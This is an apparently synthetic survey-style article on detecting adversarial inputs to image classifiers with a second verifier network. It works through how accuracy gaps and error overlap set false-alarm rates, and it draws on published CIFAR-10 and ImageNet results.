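# Accuracy gaps between primary and verifier networks and false alarms in adversarial input detection

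## How a second network is used to detect adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel it. Most of the research concerns neural networks that classify images by computing a probability for each class on a fixed list and choosing the most probable. Defenders can try to make the network harder to fool, or they can leave it unchanged and try to detect altered inputs before anyone acts on the label. One way to detect them is to run a second classifier for the same task and raise an alarm when the two labels differ. The system uses the label from the first classifier, called the primary network, and runs the second, called the verifier, only as a check. Papers also call the verifier an auxiliary or verification model.

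### How attackers make an adversarial input

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled correctly, and shifted every pixel value by .007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the altered copy a gibbon, although a person sees no difference between the two images. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the example.

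Researchers set a perturbation limit because an attacker who could change an image without limit could fool any classifier by painting the whole picture grey. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial input for an image x that the classifier correctly labels as c, a distance function d and a limit ε. It is any valid image z with d(x, z) ≤ ε to which the classifier gives a label other than c.

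Two distances recur as measures of how much an attacker changes an image. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number in the image. Under a limit of 8/255, every red, green and blue value may change at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps on its scale, or about 3% of the range. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so many small changes can give the same distance as a few large ones. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Changing every number by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, which is about the same as changing three numbers by the full range and leaving the rest unchanged.

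Five attacks appear often in work on detection. Most rely on the gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each pixel value to increase the network's error.

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel value by ε in that direction, in a single step.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps of the same sort and after each one pulls the image back inside the limit; Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual test.
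- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, approximates the network by a linear one and steps across the nearest boundary between classes, which keeps the change very small.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack, from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searches for a small change that produces a label of the attacker's choice.
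- AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, combines four attacks and leaves the user no settings to tune.

An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses a specific wrong label in advance, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. The distinction matters for a detector that compares two networks' labels, because an untargeted attack may fool both networks and still raise an alarm if they output different wrong labels.

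An adversarial input transfers if it also fools a network other than the one the attacker made it against. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found that adversarial inputs often transfer, but also described cases in which they do not. A two-network detector relies on those cases. In *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018), a targeted image made against ResNet-50, a widely used image network, fooled that network with high confidence, while VGG-16, which has a different design, gave the image its original class. This demonstration used individual images and did not give a transfer rate. Drawing on several experiments, the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) reports that untargeted attacks transfer easily between models of the same kind, whereas targeted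 attacks tend not to produce the attacker's chosen label on another model.

Whether adversarial inputs transfer to a network also depends on how it was trained. Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial inputs together with their correct labels, so that it learns to resist them. Mądry and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, using PGD to change each colour value by at most 8 steps. Their network kept 45.8% accuracy when they attacked it directly with PGD, and 86.0% when the inputs came from an attack on an ordinarily trained copy. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean inputs, meaning inputs that no attacker has altered, to 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe such a loss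 as the usual result.

All these attacks can be run without knowledge of a detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the detector and tries to evade it while also fooling the primary network. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, built an adaptive attack that seeks both a wrong label from the classifier and a low alarm score from the detector, with a weight to balance the two goals. At some weights, their original detector did little better than chance. That detector was a small network attached to the classifier, so the result does not carry over directly to a separate verifier, but it shows why a detection rate means little unless we know what the attacker knew.

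### One input through the two networks

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) classes detectors of this kind as "prediction inconsistency" methods. They treat disagreement among models as a sign of an adversarial input, because one such input may not fool every model. Some versions use a single network, running it again with parts switched off at random or on a copy of the image with fewer colours, and check whether the output changes. In *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* (2018), Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues argue that a network and its own variants share most of their structure, so a gradient-based attack affects them alike. They instead use two independently trained networks of different design, which for CIFAR-10 are a VGG16 and a ResNet50.

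Suppose both networks in such a system receive the altered panda image. The primary network labels it a gibbon, while the verifier, which the attacker did not target, gives 90% to panda and 3% to gibbon. Plain label comparison uses only each network's top label, and because the two differ, the system flags the input. For an ordinary photograph of a panda, both networks would most likely output "panda", and the system would accept the primary network's label. The attack evades detection if the verifier also outputs "gibbon". If the attack pushes the verifier to "lemur" instead, the labels still differ and the system still flags the input.

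A mismatch occurs when the two networks' top labels differ. A system can also use a mismatch score, which measures how strongly the verifier disagrees. A simple score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the primary network's label. For the altered panda, that is 1 − 0.03 = 0.97. The system flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold, which the designer can set from scores on clean inputs alone, as *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) does. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) similarly pairs the classifier with an auxiliary model trained in a fundamentally different way and flags an image when their probabilities differ greatly. Monteiro and colleagues feed all the probabilities from both networks to a third, small classifier, which they train to tell attacks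 from clean images.

After flagging an input, the system may refuse it, pass it to a person, or run a slower check, such as one using a larger group of models. Metzen and colleagues suggest that a partly autonomous machine could switch off autonomous operation and ask a human to step in, and that a face-recognition system could have a person confirm the identity. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), which names driving perception, content moderation and access control as uses, assumes that the provider already has a fallback for refused inputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that sends the inputs it marks as uncertain to security analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs, researchers identified 100 adversarial ones, or one in 46. These inputs were sent for review because of uncertainty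 rather than a mismatch between two networks, but with either trigger, someone has to review the other 45 inputs for each adversarial one.

### Counting false alarms and missed attacks

Every input is either clean or adversarial, and the detector either flags it or accepts it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Detector flags the input | Detector accepts the input |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | False alarm (false positive) | Correct acceptance (true negative) |
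| Successful adversarial input | Detected attack (true positive) | Missed attack (false negative) |

The false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags. The detection rate is the share of successful adversarial inputs that it flags. It excludes altered images that the primary network still labels correctly, because they have done no harm and counting them would make the rate harder to interpret.

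*KoALA* (2025) also detects attacks by comparing labels, but it defines true and false positives differently. It counts an attacked input as a true positive if the system accepts it and labels it correctly, and a clean input as a false positive if the system accepts it and labels it wrongly. The resulting rates combine the classifier's errors with the detector's, so they cannot be compared with the rates in the table above.

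When the detector uses a mismatch score, lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean inputs. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Plain label comparison has no threshold, so it yields a single point. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The "detection rate at 5% false alarms" is the height of the curve at the point where the detector flags 5% of clean inputs.

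A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose a detector is tested on 100 clean and 100 adversarial inputs. For 94 of the clean inputs, the verifier agrees with the primary network and the score is below 0.2. For the other six, the verifier assigns high confidence to a wrong class and the score is 0.99. All 100 adversarial inputs score about 0.9. A random adversarial input then outscores a random clean one 94% of the time, so the AUC is 0.94. But any threshold low enough to catch even one attack also flags the six clean inputs, a false-alarm rate of 6%, so the detector catches no attacks if false alarms are limited to 5%.

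Another detector might score 88 of the 100 adversarial inputs higher than any clean one and scatter the other 12 randomly among the clean inputs. Its AUC is 0.88 plus half of 0.12, which is again 0.94, and at a 5% false alarm rate it catches about 89 of the adversarial inputs.

The AUC sets a lower bound on the detection rate at a given false-alarm rate. The ROC curve never falls as the false-alarm rate rises, so if the detection rate at 5% false alarms is t, the curve is at or below t from 0 to 5%. The area above the curve, 1 − AUC, is then at least 0.05 × (1 − t), so t is at least 1 − (1 − AUC)/0.05. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) gives only AUCs for its test on CIFAR-10: 0.982 against PGD, 0.972 against AutoAttack and 0.880 against FGSM. These imply detection rates at 5% false alarms of at least 64% for PGD and 44% for AutoAttack. The bound is below zero,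 and therefore uninformative, for FGSM at 5% false alarms and for all three attacks at 1%.

The low end of the curve matters most in practice because attacks are usually a small share of traffic. In the *USAD* (2026) example of 1,000 queries, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 50 false alarms, compared with ten attacks if 1% of the queries are adversarial and one if 0.1% are. Some recent papers take this into account. *NeuroTrace* (2026) also reports the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate and the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, and Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) examine their detector at low false-alarm rates in *A Few Large Shifts*.

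Monteiro and colleagues, whose design is closest to the one at issue, report accuracy, AUC and detection rate but no false-alarm rate. About half of their test inputs were attacks, and against FGSM on CIFAR-10 the detector's accuracy and detection rate were both 93%, which implies a false-alarm rate of roughly 7%. Their AUC equals their accuracy to two decimals for every attack. A yes-or-no output on balanced data would produce this match, so the AUC probably can't be used to judge how the detector would perform at a false-alarm rate of 1% or 5%.

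Any verifier can be expected to raise some false alarms, because it also makes mistakes on clean inputs. In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, the classifier and the auxiliary model agreed 90% of the time. If that rate holds for clean inputs, flagging every mismatch would raise a false alarm on one in ten of them.

The accuracy gap is the primary network's accuracy on clean inputs minus the verifier's, in percentage points. It was 0.46 points between the two CIFAR-10 networks of Monteiro and colleagues, with VGG16 as the primary network. It is 7.9 points when the ordinary network of Mądry and colleagues is the primary and their adversarially trained network is the verifier. The two networks must disagree on at least that percentage of clean inputs. The remaining questions are how many more false alarms a less accurate verifier causes and what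 a designer can do about them.

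## What an accuracy gap implies for mismatches on clean and attacked inputs

The accuracy gap sets a minimum rate of mismatches on clean inputs. How far the actual rate exceeds this minimum depends on how often the two networks err on the same inputs and give the same wrong label. One verifier can therefore raise twice as many false alarms as another of the same accuracy.

### The range of possible mismatch rates

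Let a and b be the accuracies of the primary and verifier networks on clean inputs, and let D be the share of clean inputs on which their labels differ. D is the false-alarm rate of a detector that flags every label mismatch.

Suppose the primary network has accuracy a = 95%, the verifier has accuracy b = 85%, and both label the same 10,000 clean inputs, each from one of ten classes. The primary network makes 500 errors and the verifier makes 1,500. Suppose also that the verifier errs on 400 of the 500 inputs the primary network gets wrong. The other entries in the table follow by subtraction.

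| | Verifier right | Verifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary network right | 8,400 | 1,100 | 9,500 |
| Primary network wrong | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 8,500 | 1,500 | 10,000 |

The two networks' labels match when both are right, because each input has only one correct label. The labels differ when exactly one network is right, which gives 1,100 + 100 = 1,200 mismatches. The networks may also give different wrong labels on the 400 inputs that both get wrong. If they do so on half of these inputs, the total rises to 1,400 mismatches and D is 14%, four percentage points more than the accuracy gap. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) also splits disagreement into cases where one classifier is right and cases where both are wrong with different labels.

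The same count works for any pair of networks. Let v be the share of inputs that only the verifier gets right, and w the share on which both networks err with different labels. Each network's accuracy is the share of inputs that both get right plus the share that it alone gets right. The share that only the primary network gets right must therefore be a − b + v. Adding the three kinds of mismatch gives

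D = (a − b) + 2v + w.

In the example, this is 10% + 2 × 1% + 2% = 14%.

If the verifier is less accurate than the primary network, D reaches its minimum of a − b when v and w are both zero. This happens when the errors are nested (the verifier errs on every input that the primary network gets wrong) and the verifier gives the same wrong label as the primary network each time. In the example, the verifier would repeat all 500 of the primary network's errors and add 1,000 of its own, so D would be 10%. If the verifier is more accurate, the same reasoning with the roles swapped gives a minimum of b − a, so the lower limit is |a − b| in either case.

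A mismatch requires at least one network to be wrong, so D cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, (1 − a) + (1 − b), or 100% if that sum is larger. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove this as a lemma in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*. D equals the sum when the errors are disjoint, meaning that the networks never err on the same input. In the example, this gives 500 + 1,500 = 2,000 mismatches, or 20%. If the error rates add up to more than 100%, the networks must both err on some inputs. D can still reach 100% in that case, but only with three or more classes, because with two classes, networks that are both wrong give the same label.

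*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives a lower limit of 1% and an upper limit of 19% for accuracies of 90% and 91%. The paper studies predictive churn, the share of inputs whose label changes when a company replaces one version of a model with another. Churn is the same quantity as D, so measurements of churn also measure how often a verifier would raise a false alarm.

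Errors are independent if the verifier is equally likely to err whether the primary network is right or wrong. In the example, the verifier would then be wrong on 15% of the 9,500 inputs the primary network gets right (1,425) and right on 85% of the 500 it gets wrong (425), for a total of 1,850 mismatches. Both networks would be wrong on the other 75 inputs of those 500, so D lies between 18.5% and 19.25%, depending on how many of the 75 receive two different wrong labels.

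| How the errors fall | Only the verifier right | Both wrong, different labels | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested, same wrong labels | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 400 shared errors, half with different labels | 100 | 200 | 14% |
| Independent | 425 | 0 to 75 | 18.5% to 19.25% |
| Disjoint | 500 | 0 | 20% |

Independent errors are almost the worst case for false alarms, because two accurate networks that err independently seldom err on the same input. Keeping false alarms low requires a verifier that shares the primary network's errors on clean inputs. Even then, comparing labels alone with this verifier produces at least 10% false alarms, which is too many for a system that can tolerate only 5%.

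### How much the errors of real networks overlap

The error overlap of two networks is the share of inputs that both get right or both get wrong. In the example it is (8,400 + 400)/10,000, or 88%. This number is hard to interpret on its own, because accurate networks overlap a great deal by chance. Two independent observers who are each 95% accurate are both right or both wrong on 90.5% of items, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates, and at 71.9% accuracy the figure is still about 60%.

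Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for chance with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between raters. The overlap expected from independent errors is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), and

kappa = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap).

A kappa of 0 means the networks overlap only as much as they would if their errors were independent, and a kappa of 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same inputs. In the example, the expected overlap is 81.5%, so kappa is 6.5/18.5, or about 0.35.

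A gap in accuracy limits how high kappa can go. If the verifier in the example repeated all of the primary network's errors, the overlap would be 90% and kappa only 0.46. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, point out that kappa is 0 if one classifier is perfect, whatever the other's accuracy. A low kappa between two networks of unequal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that they fail on different inputs. Kappa is easier to interpret when the accuracies are equal. Klein and colleagues prove that if one classifier copies some of the other's answers and gives the rest independently, kappa equals the share of answers copied.

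Kappa also counts two different wrong labels as agreement, so it misses those mismatches, because it uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, note that two models that are always wrong in different ways would get a perfect score. They propose CAPA, which compares the answers themselves. To estimate how often two models would give the same wrong answer by chance, CAPA assumes that each model's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options.

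If we treat the ten classes in the example as ten options and use only the top labels, the networks agree on 86% of inputs, against 80.8% expected by chance. CAPA is then 0.27, compared with a kappa of 0.35. The false-alarm rate D is (1 − CAPA) × (1 − chance agreement), which here is 0.73 × 19.2%, or 14%. The same calculation with kappa gives 12%, because it leaves out the 200 inputs on which both networks are wrong with different labels.

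Real image classifiers overlap far more than they would if their errors were independent. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a standard test of photographs in 1,000 classes. The overlap averaged 85% across all 2,145 pairs, compared with 62% for independent errors. One reason is that some images are easy or hard for nearly every model. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all 66 were wrong on 4.7%.

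The overlap and the two error rates determine how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurs. The share of inputs that both networks get wrong is half of (the sum of the error rates + the overlap − 1). D is at least 1 − overlap, which is its value if the networks give the same wrong label on every shared error. If their wrong labels always differ, D reaches its maximum of 1 − overlap + the share that both get wrong. For the ImageNet models, whose mean accuracy was 75.6%, this gives an average D between 15% and 32%. The range is wide because the models err together on about 17% of images, and the overlap does not measure how often their wrong labels differ.

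The range is much narrower for accurate networks. Mania and colleagues also compared 20 CIFAR-10 networks produced by an automated search. Their mean accuracy was 96.8% and their mean overlap was 97.5%, whereas independent errors would give an overlap of about 93.8%. The average D for these pairs must therefore lie between 2.5% and about 4.5%.

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) gives more direct evidence of what happens as the accuracy gap widens. It compares pairs of the same 66 ImageNet models, whose accuracies differ widely, and measures how often the weaker model is right and the stronger one wrong. If the weaker model is the verifier, this frequency is v in the formula for D. It was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs, and it fell as the gap grew. A much weaker network is seldom right where a much stronger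 one is wrong, so their errors are nearly nested. The lower limit on D is therefore a better guide than the upper one when the gap is wide, provided that the networks' wrong labels mostly agree.

At the other extreme, Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured D with no accuracy gap. They trained the same network ten times on the same data, varying the random starting weights and the order of training images, and counted how often the runs disagreed. They reported separate rates for images that a run classified correctly and images that it misclassified, so v and w can be calculated from their results. The last two columns below come from that calculation.

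| Test set | Accuracy | D | Exactly one run right (2v) | Both wrong, different labels (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 16.7% | 10.0% |

On CIFAR-10, D was about half the roughly 11% that independent errors would give, but a verifier with the same design and accuracy as the primary network would still flag one clean image in 18. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it would flag more than one in four. Images that both networks misclassify with different labels account for a small part of D on CIFAR-10 and around 40% of it on the other two test sets, so kappa alone would badly understate the false alarms on those two.

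Some of this disagreement is hard to remove. In a separate experiment with a smaller CIFAR-10 network, Bhojanapalli and colleagues fixed both the starting weights and the order of the training images. Repeated runs agreed on every image when they used a CPU, but still disagreed on 3.7% of images when they used a GPU, where small differences in the arithmetic remain.

Published values of kappa vary much more. On 160 images reduced to outlines, Geirhos and colleagues found values as high as 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in design and depth. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports only 0.23 ± 0.07 between deep networks on a neural dataset, and attributes the earlier high values to biases in the decoders that turn network features into labels.

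Small samples add to the uncertainty. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of classifiers and found that the 95% confidence interval for kappa is about 0.2 wide even with 400 images. A designer would do better to measure D directly by running both networks on a large set of clean inputs and counting the mismatches, which doesn't require correct labels. With 10,000 inputs and a D of 14%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points.

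The measurement holds only for inputs like those in the sample. Mania and Sra describe a study in which other researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 set and by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet set. Nobody had attacked these images, so any mismatch on them would be a false alarm. If both networks in the running example lost 10 points of accuracy, the gap between them would still be 10 points, but the upper limit on D would double to 40%.

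There is less evidence outside image classification. Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes on multiple-choice questions become more alike as the models become more capable. If the same is true of a primary network and its verifier, improving both would reduce false alarms by more than the gain in accuracy alone suggests.

### Which alarms count as false

So far, every flagged clean input has counted as a false alarm. Some papers exclude clean inputs that the primary network misclassifies. *Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2019) defines the false positive rate on clean inputs as the share of correctly classified clean inputs that the system flags. Its primary network is 69.5% accurate on ImageNet, so this definition excludes about 30% of clean inputs.

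Among the inputs the primary network gets right, a mismatch occurs exactly when the verifier is wrong. The mismatch rate among them is therefore at least (a − b)/a, or zero if the verifier is more accurate. In the running example, the minimum is 1,000/9,500, or 10.5%. The actual rate is 1,100/9,500, or 11.6%, compared with 14% among all clean inputs.

False alarms can be measured over all clean images or only over those the primary network classifies correctly, and the choice matters more when the primary network is less accurate. In the ImageNet experiment of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, repeated runs disagreed on 5.87% of correctly classified images and 44.77% of misclassified ones, or 15.22% overall. If two such runs served as primary and verifier, the false-alarm rate would be about 6% over correctly classified images and 15% over all images.

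Counting only correctly classified inputs also favours an accurate verifier. Suppose we swap the roles in the running example, so that the 85% network is the primary network and the 95% network is the verifier. The two networks still disagree on the same inputs, so D stays at 14% and the system still flags 1,400 clean inputs. But the new primary network is right on 8,500 inputs, and the verifier is wrong on only 100 of them, so the mismatch rate among correctly classified inputs drops from 11.6% to 1.2%.

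Whether an alarm on a misclassified clean input is "false" depends on what the alarm is for. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) addresses a similar question about model updates, treating a change from a wrong label to the right one as ideal and a change from one wrong label to another as benign. For a detector, both kinds of mismatch can be useful, because the system only withholds the primary network's label, which is wrong in both cases, and does not adopt the verifier's label.

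In selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer, such an alarm counts as a gain. Systems are judged by how many inputs they answer and how often those answers are wrong, and abstaining from a wrong prediction lowers the error rate. In the running example, the system accepts 8,600 clean inputs and labels 8,400 of them correctly, which raises accuracy on accepted inputs from 95% to 97.7%. Label comparison cannot catch the other 200 because both networks give them the same wrong label.

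To achieve this gain, the system withholds 1,100 correct labels while stopping 300 wrong ones, or nearly four correct labels for each error stopped. If the primary network's errors were nested inside the verifier's and their wrong labels were identical, D would be at its 10% minimum, but all 1,000 alarms would fall on inputs that the primary network gets right, so the system would stop no errors. If the verifier is instead the more accurate network and its errors are nested inside the primary network's, every alarm on a clean input stops an error.

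If each alarm sends the input to a person who checks the label, 300 of the 1,400 reviews in the example correct a mistake, so they are hardly wasted. If each alarm instead blocks a user or opens a security investigation, all 1,400 are false alarms, because nobody attacked anything. D is the better figure for planning in both cases, because the correct labels aren't known in advance in a running system and someone has to deal with every alarm. The alarm rate among correctly classified inputs is also useful because it shows how often the detector interferes with a correct answer.

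### What label comparison detects on attacked inputs

Plain label comparison misses a successful attack on the primary network only if the verifier gives the same wrong label. Its detection rate for successful attacks is therefore one minus the share that produce the same wrong label in both networks.

Suppose an attacker produces 1,000 inputs that fool the primary network. The verifier labels 600 correctly, gives 150 a wrong label that differs from the primary network's, and gives 250 the same wrong label. The system flags the 750 inputs on which the networks disagree, a detection rate of 75%. The verifier's accuracy under attack, here 60%, is a lower bound on the detection rate because every input it labels correctly is flagged. The other 15 percentage points come from inputs to which the networks give different wrong labels. On clean inputs, such disagreements add to the false alarms.

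Results from Wei and colleagues give such a lower bound. They made adversarial images against their primary network and tested four candidate verifiers, with clean accuracies of 67% to 73.5%, on the same images. Across ten attacks, the verifiers labelled 70% to 93% of the images correctly. One of the attacks, BIM, which repeats the FGSM step several times, fooled the primary network on every image, while the verifiers labelled 77% to 85% correctly. Comparing the primary network's labels with those of any one verifier would therefore have caught at least 77% of the BIM images. The true rates may be higher, because a verifier's wrong label can also differ from the primary network's, and Wei and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

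The verifiers did better on attacked images than on clean ones, probably because the attacked images were easier to begin with. Wei and colleagues made them from the first 100 validation images that the primary network classified correctly, and images that one network gets right tend to be easier for others too. The clean accuracies come from a less selective set. The attacks targeted only the primary network, so the results show how well the verifiers resist transferred attacks, but not how they would perform against an attacker who targets both networks.

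Detection rates, like false-alarm rates, depend on what the researchers count. *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2018) uses a second network that outputs a string of binary values instead of a class. Each class has its own secret code, and the system flags an input whose output matches none of the codes. On handwritten digits, the primary network was 99.25% accurate and the second network 98.62%. Zhao and colleagues count an attack as detected if the second network either flags it or classifies it correctly. When an attack fools the primary network, a correct label from the second network always produces a mismatch, so the second condition fits label comparison well.

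However, the reported detection rates are percentages of all the adversarial images generated, including those that failed to fool the primary network. At the weaker of two FGSM settings, only 49.6% of the images fooled it, and the detection rate was 96.26%. If the second network handled every failed attack correctly, it could have detected as few as 92.5% of the successful ones. The correction is small here, but it could be large for a weak attack and a mediocre detector.

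The accuracy gap does not determine any of these detection rates, because it is measured only on clean inputs. A verifier that is an exact copy of the primary network has no accuracy gap and raises no false alarms, but it detects nothing, because every attack that fools one network fools the other in the same way. A verifier with the same accuracy but different weaknesses might detect nearly everything. In the data from Wei and colleagues, two verifiers each had a clean accuracy of 67%, but one classified 77% of the BIM images correctly and the other 84%. With at most 100 images, the difference could be partly due to chance.

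A verifier can also have a high detection rate without distinguishing attacked inputs from clean ones. For example, a verifier that ignores the image and picks one of ten labels at random will disagree with the primary network 90% of the time, whatever label the primary network gives. It therefore flags 90% of attacked inputs, more than the 75% in the example above, but it also flags 90% of clean inputs.

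The same effect appears in a milder form with any inaccurate verifier. Attacks usually start from images that the primary network classifies correctly, and the verifier in the running example mislabels 11.6% of those when they are clean. If the 1,000 attacked inputs came from such images, about 116 of them would have raised an alarm even without the attack. Some of the 750 detections may therefore come from the verifier's ordinary mistakes rather than from its resistance to the attack.

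Choosing a verifier that errs on the same inputs as the primary network lowers D, but it could make attacks harder to detect, since two very similar networks may also share weaknesses. Wei and colleagues instead favour groups of models with low kappa, accepting more disagreement on clean inputs in the hope that fewer attacks will fool all the models at once.

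## The case for a verifier as accurate as the primary network

A designer can limit false alarms by choosing a verifier about as accurate as the primary network. The accuracy gap is then close to zero, and so is the minimum mismatch rate on clean inputs. Advocates of this design argue that an accurate verifier can still resist an attack on another network. A gradient-based attack exploits one particular network, so the same changes to an input may have little effect on a network with a different architecture. If that is right, a verifier with a different architecture but similar accuracy can detect attacks while raising few false alarms.

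### Equal accuracy, different architecture

Monteiro and colleagues set these same two requirements, matching performance and "significant structural differences". Their CIFAR-10 networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, were 92.50% and 92.04% accurate. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they paired a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, with a fully connected one, in which every pixel feeds every unit in the next layer. These were 97.57% and 96.62% accurate.

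The third classifier in Monteiro and colleagues' system is a support vector machine (SVM), which takes both networks' probabilities as input and learns a boundary between two groups of examples. To train and test it, they took 10,000 images for each type of attack and altered about half of them. For each altered image, they picked one of the two networks at random as the target and increased the distortion until that network made a mistake.

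The calculation that gave a false-alarm rate of about 7% for FGSM also works for the other attacks. When half the inputs are attacks, accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean images the detector accepts. The false-alarm rate is therefore 1 + detection rate − 2 × accuracy. The last column below shows the results for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Accuracy | Detection rate | Implied false-alarm rate |
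|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 93% | 93% | 7% |
| IGSM (FGSM repeated in small steps) | 93% | 94% | 8% |
| JSMA (alters the most influential pixels) | 93% | 97% | 11% |
| DeepFool | 91% | 91% | 9% |

The MNIST results imply false-alarm rates of 7% to 10%, though rounding in the published figures could move any of these rates by about 1.5 percentage points. Even so, a pair of networks that differed in accuracy by less than half a percentage point produced false alarms on roughly one clean image in eleven.

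The true rates are probably higher on new images, because the clean images came from the two networks' training set. Networks usually make fewer errors on images they were trained on, so these two probably agreed more often. Their error rates on test images, 7.5% and 8.0%, allow a mismatch rate between 0.5% and 15.5%. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' experiment, two runs of a single design with 94% accuracy disagreed on 5.7% of test images. Two different designs with 92% accuracy would probably disagree at least that often.

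About half the attacks counted in the detection rates targeted the network that would serve as the verifier, and an attack that fools only the verifier does not harm the system's output. Monteiro and colleagues do not separate the two halves, so the detection rate for attacks on the primary network could be somewhat higher or lower than the rate in the table.

Unlike plain label comparison, the SVM has to be trained on examples of attacks, so it works less well if those examples are unrepresentative. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on one of the four gradient-based attacks was 89% to 93% accurate on the others. A detector trained only on blurred images was 67% to 80% accurate on the gradient-based attacks. On MNIST, the blur-trained detector was only 54% to 66% accurate, not much better than guessing.

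### Selecting accurate verifiers that disagree

Wei and colleagues turned the same idea into a rule for selecting networks. *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception* (Wei and Liu, 2020) uses this rule in a system called XEnsemble. The designer collects networks with varied architectures and clean accuracy comparable to the primary network's, then calculates kappa for each possible team and prefers the teams with the lowest average kappa. This version of kappa compares the labels themselves, not just whether each label is right or wrong.

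Wei and Liu argue that a team of weaker networks would make a poor defence. But all the verifiers they tested met their requirement of accuracy comparable to the primary network's, so the results do not show how much worse a weaker team would be. On CIFAR-10, the primary network was a DenseNet with 94.84% accuracy. The five candidate verifiers were ResNets with accuracies between 91.84% and 92.77%, so verifiers up to three points less accurate counted as comparable.

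XEnsemble outputs the label its team chooses and flags the input if the members disagree too much, so it can correct the primary network as well as reject inputs. Its published accuracy on clean inputs, 96.04% for the best CIFAR-10 team, counts every flagged input as a success. Counting flagged inputs separately from correct labels shows the false alarms more clearly.

| Clean inputs | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
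|---|---|---|
| Correct label, primary network alone | 94.84% | 69.5% |
| Correct label, best team | 94.12% | 67.0% |
| Flagged by best team | 1.92% | 13.5% |
| Wrong label accepted, best team | 3.96% | 19.5% |

XEnsemble's false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 is lower than any of its five verifiers could achieve in a plain label comparison with the DenseNet. The verifier closest to the DenseNet in accuracy is 2.07 points behind it, so the two must disagree on at least 2.07% of clean inputs. XEnsemble can flag fewer because the other team members outvote some of the disagreements, which isn't possible with only one verifier.

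On ImageNet, the best team flags more than one clean input in eight. This lowers the share of inputs that receive a wrong label from 30.5% to 19.5%, and the share that receive a correct one by only 2.5 points. All the ImageNet shares are multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit a sample of only 200 images, so they may be imprecise.

### The Prediction Inconsistency Detector

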